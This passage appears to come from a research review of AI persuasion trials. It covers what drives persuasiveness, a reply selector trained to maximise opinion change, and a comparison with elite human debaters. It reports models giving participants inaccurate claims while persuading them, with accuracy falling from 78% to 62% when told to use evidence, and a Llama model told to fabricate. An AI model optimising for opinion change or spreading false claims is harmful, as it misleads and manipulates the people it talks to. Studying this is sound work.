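The 0.43 figure measures the value of knowing about someone in advance, not the value of modelling them. People in the comparison group also talked with the model for several turns and could tell it what they thought, so a model that adapted well during the conversation would gain little from a profile. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message. This might reflect such adaptation, but conversations also gave the model room for more arguments.

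The amount of information is a better-supported explanation. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the trial, those that led models to make more factual claims were also more persuasive. Strategies that depend more on the listener, such as appealing to the person's own moral values, did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. The 0.30 points per claim is a correlation, though, and strategies that produce more claims may differ in other ways.

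One result suggests that predicting the listener can also help. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, given the conversation so far. At each turn, this model, which was separate from the one writing the replies, picked the best of at least 12 candidates, much like the listener check in the Wavelength study. With the open models, this method added 2.32 points but only 1.15 factual claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points. The rest could come from choosing replies that suited the person or ones that work on nearly everyone.

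Responses with more information were also less accurate. When GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that fact-checking rated as accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. Explicitly telling a large Llama model to make things up produced more inaccurate claims but no more persuasion, and across the trial, inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once the total number of claims was accounted for. Many participants received false claims from a model that was trying to persuade them, but these look more like a by-product of making so many claims than an attempt to create particular false beliefs.

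A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested the role of quantity by limiting how much the AI wrote. It compared models with elite debaters, including world champions, who had practised against the AI and studied its replies. The models changed opinions by 4.1 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and cut its messages from nearly 300 words to about 51, its lead disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

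Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more factual claims per conversation, but they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which was not significant. This doesn't count against the role of information, because 1.6 claims at 0.30 points each would add only about half a point, too little for the trial to detect. The limits on the AI changed both its speed and the length of its messages, so it is unclear which mattered. Quantity also doesn't explain everything the models did. With only 51 words per message, a model has to be selective about what it says, and it still did as well as the coached debaters, though in somewhat longer conversations.
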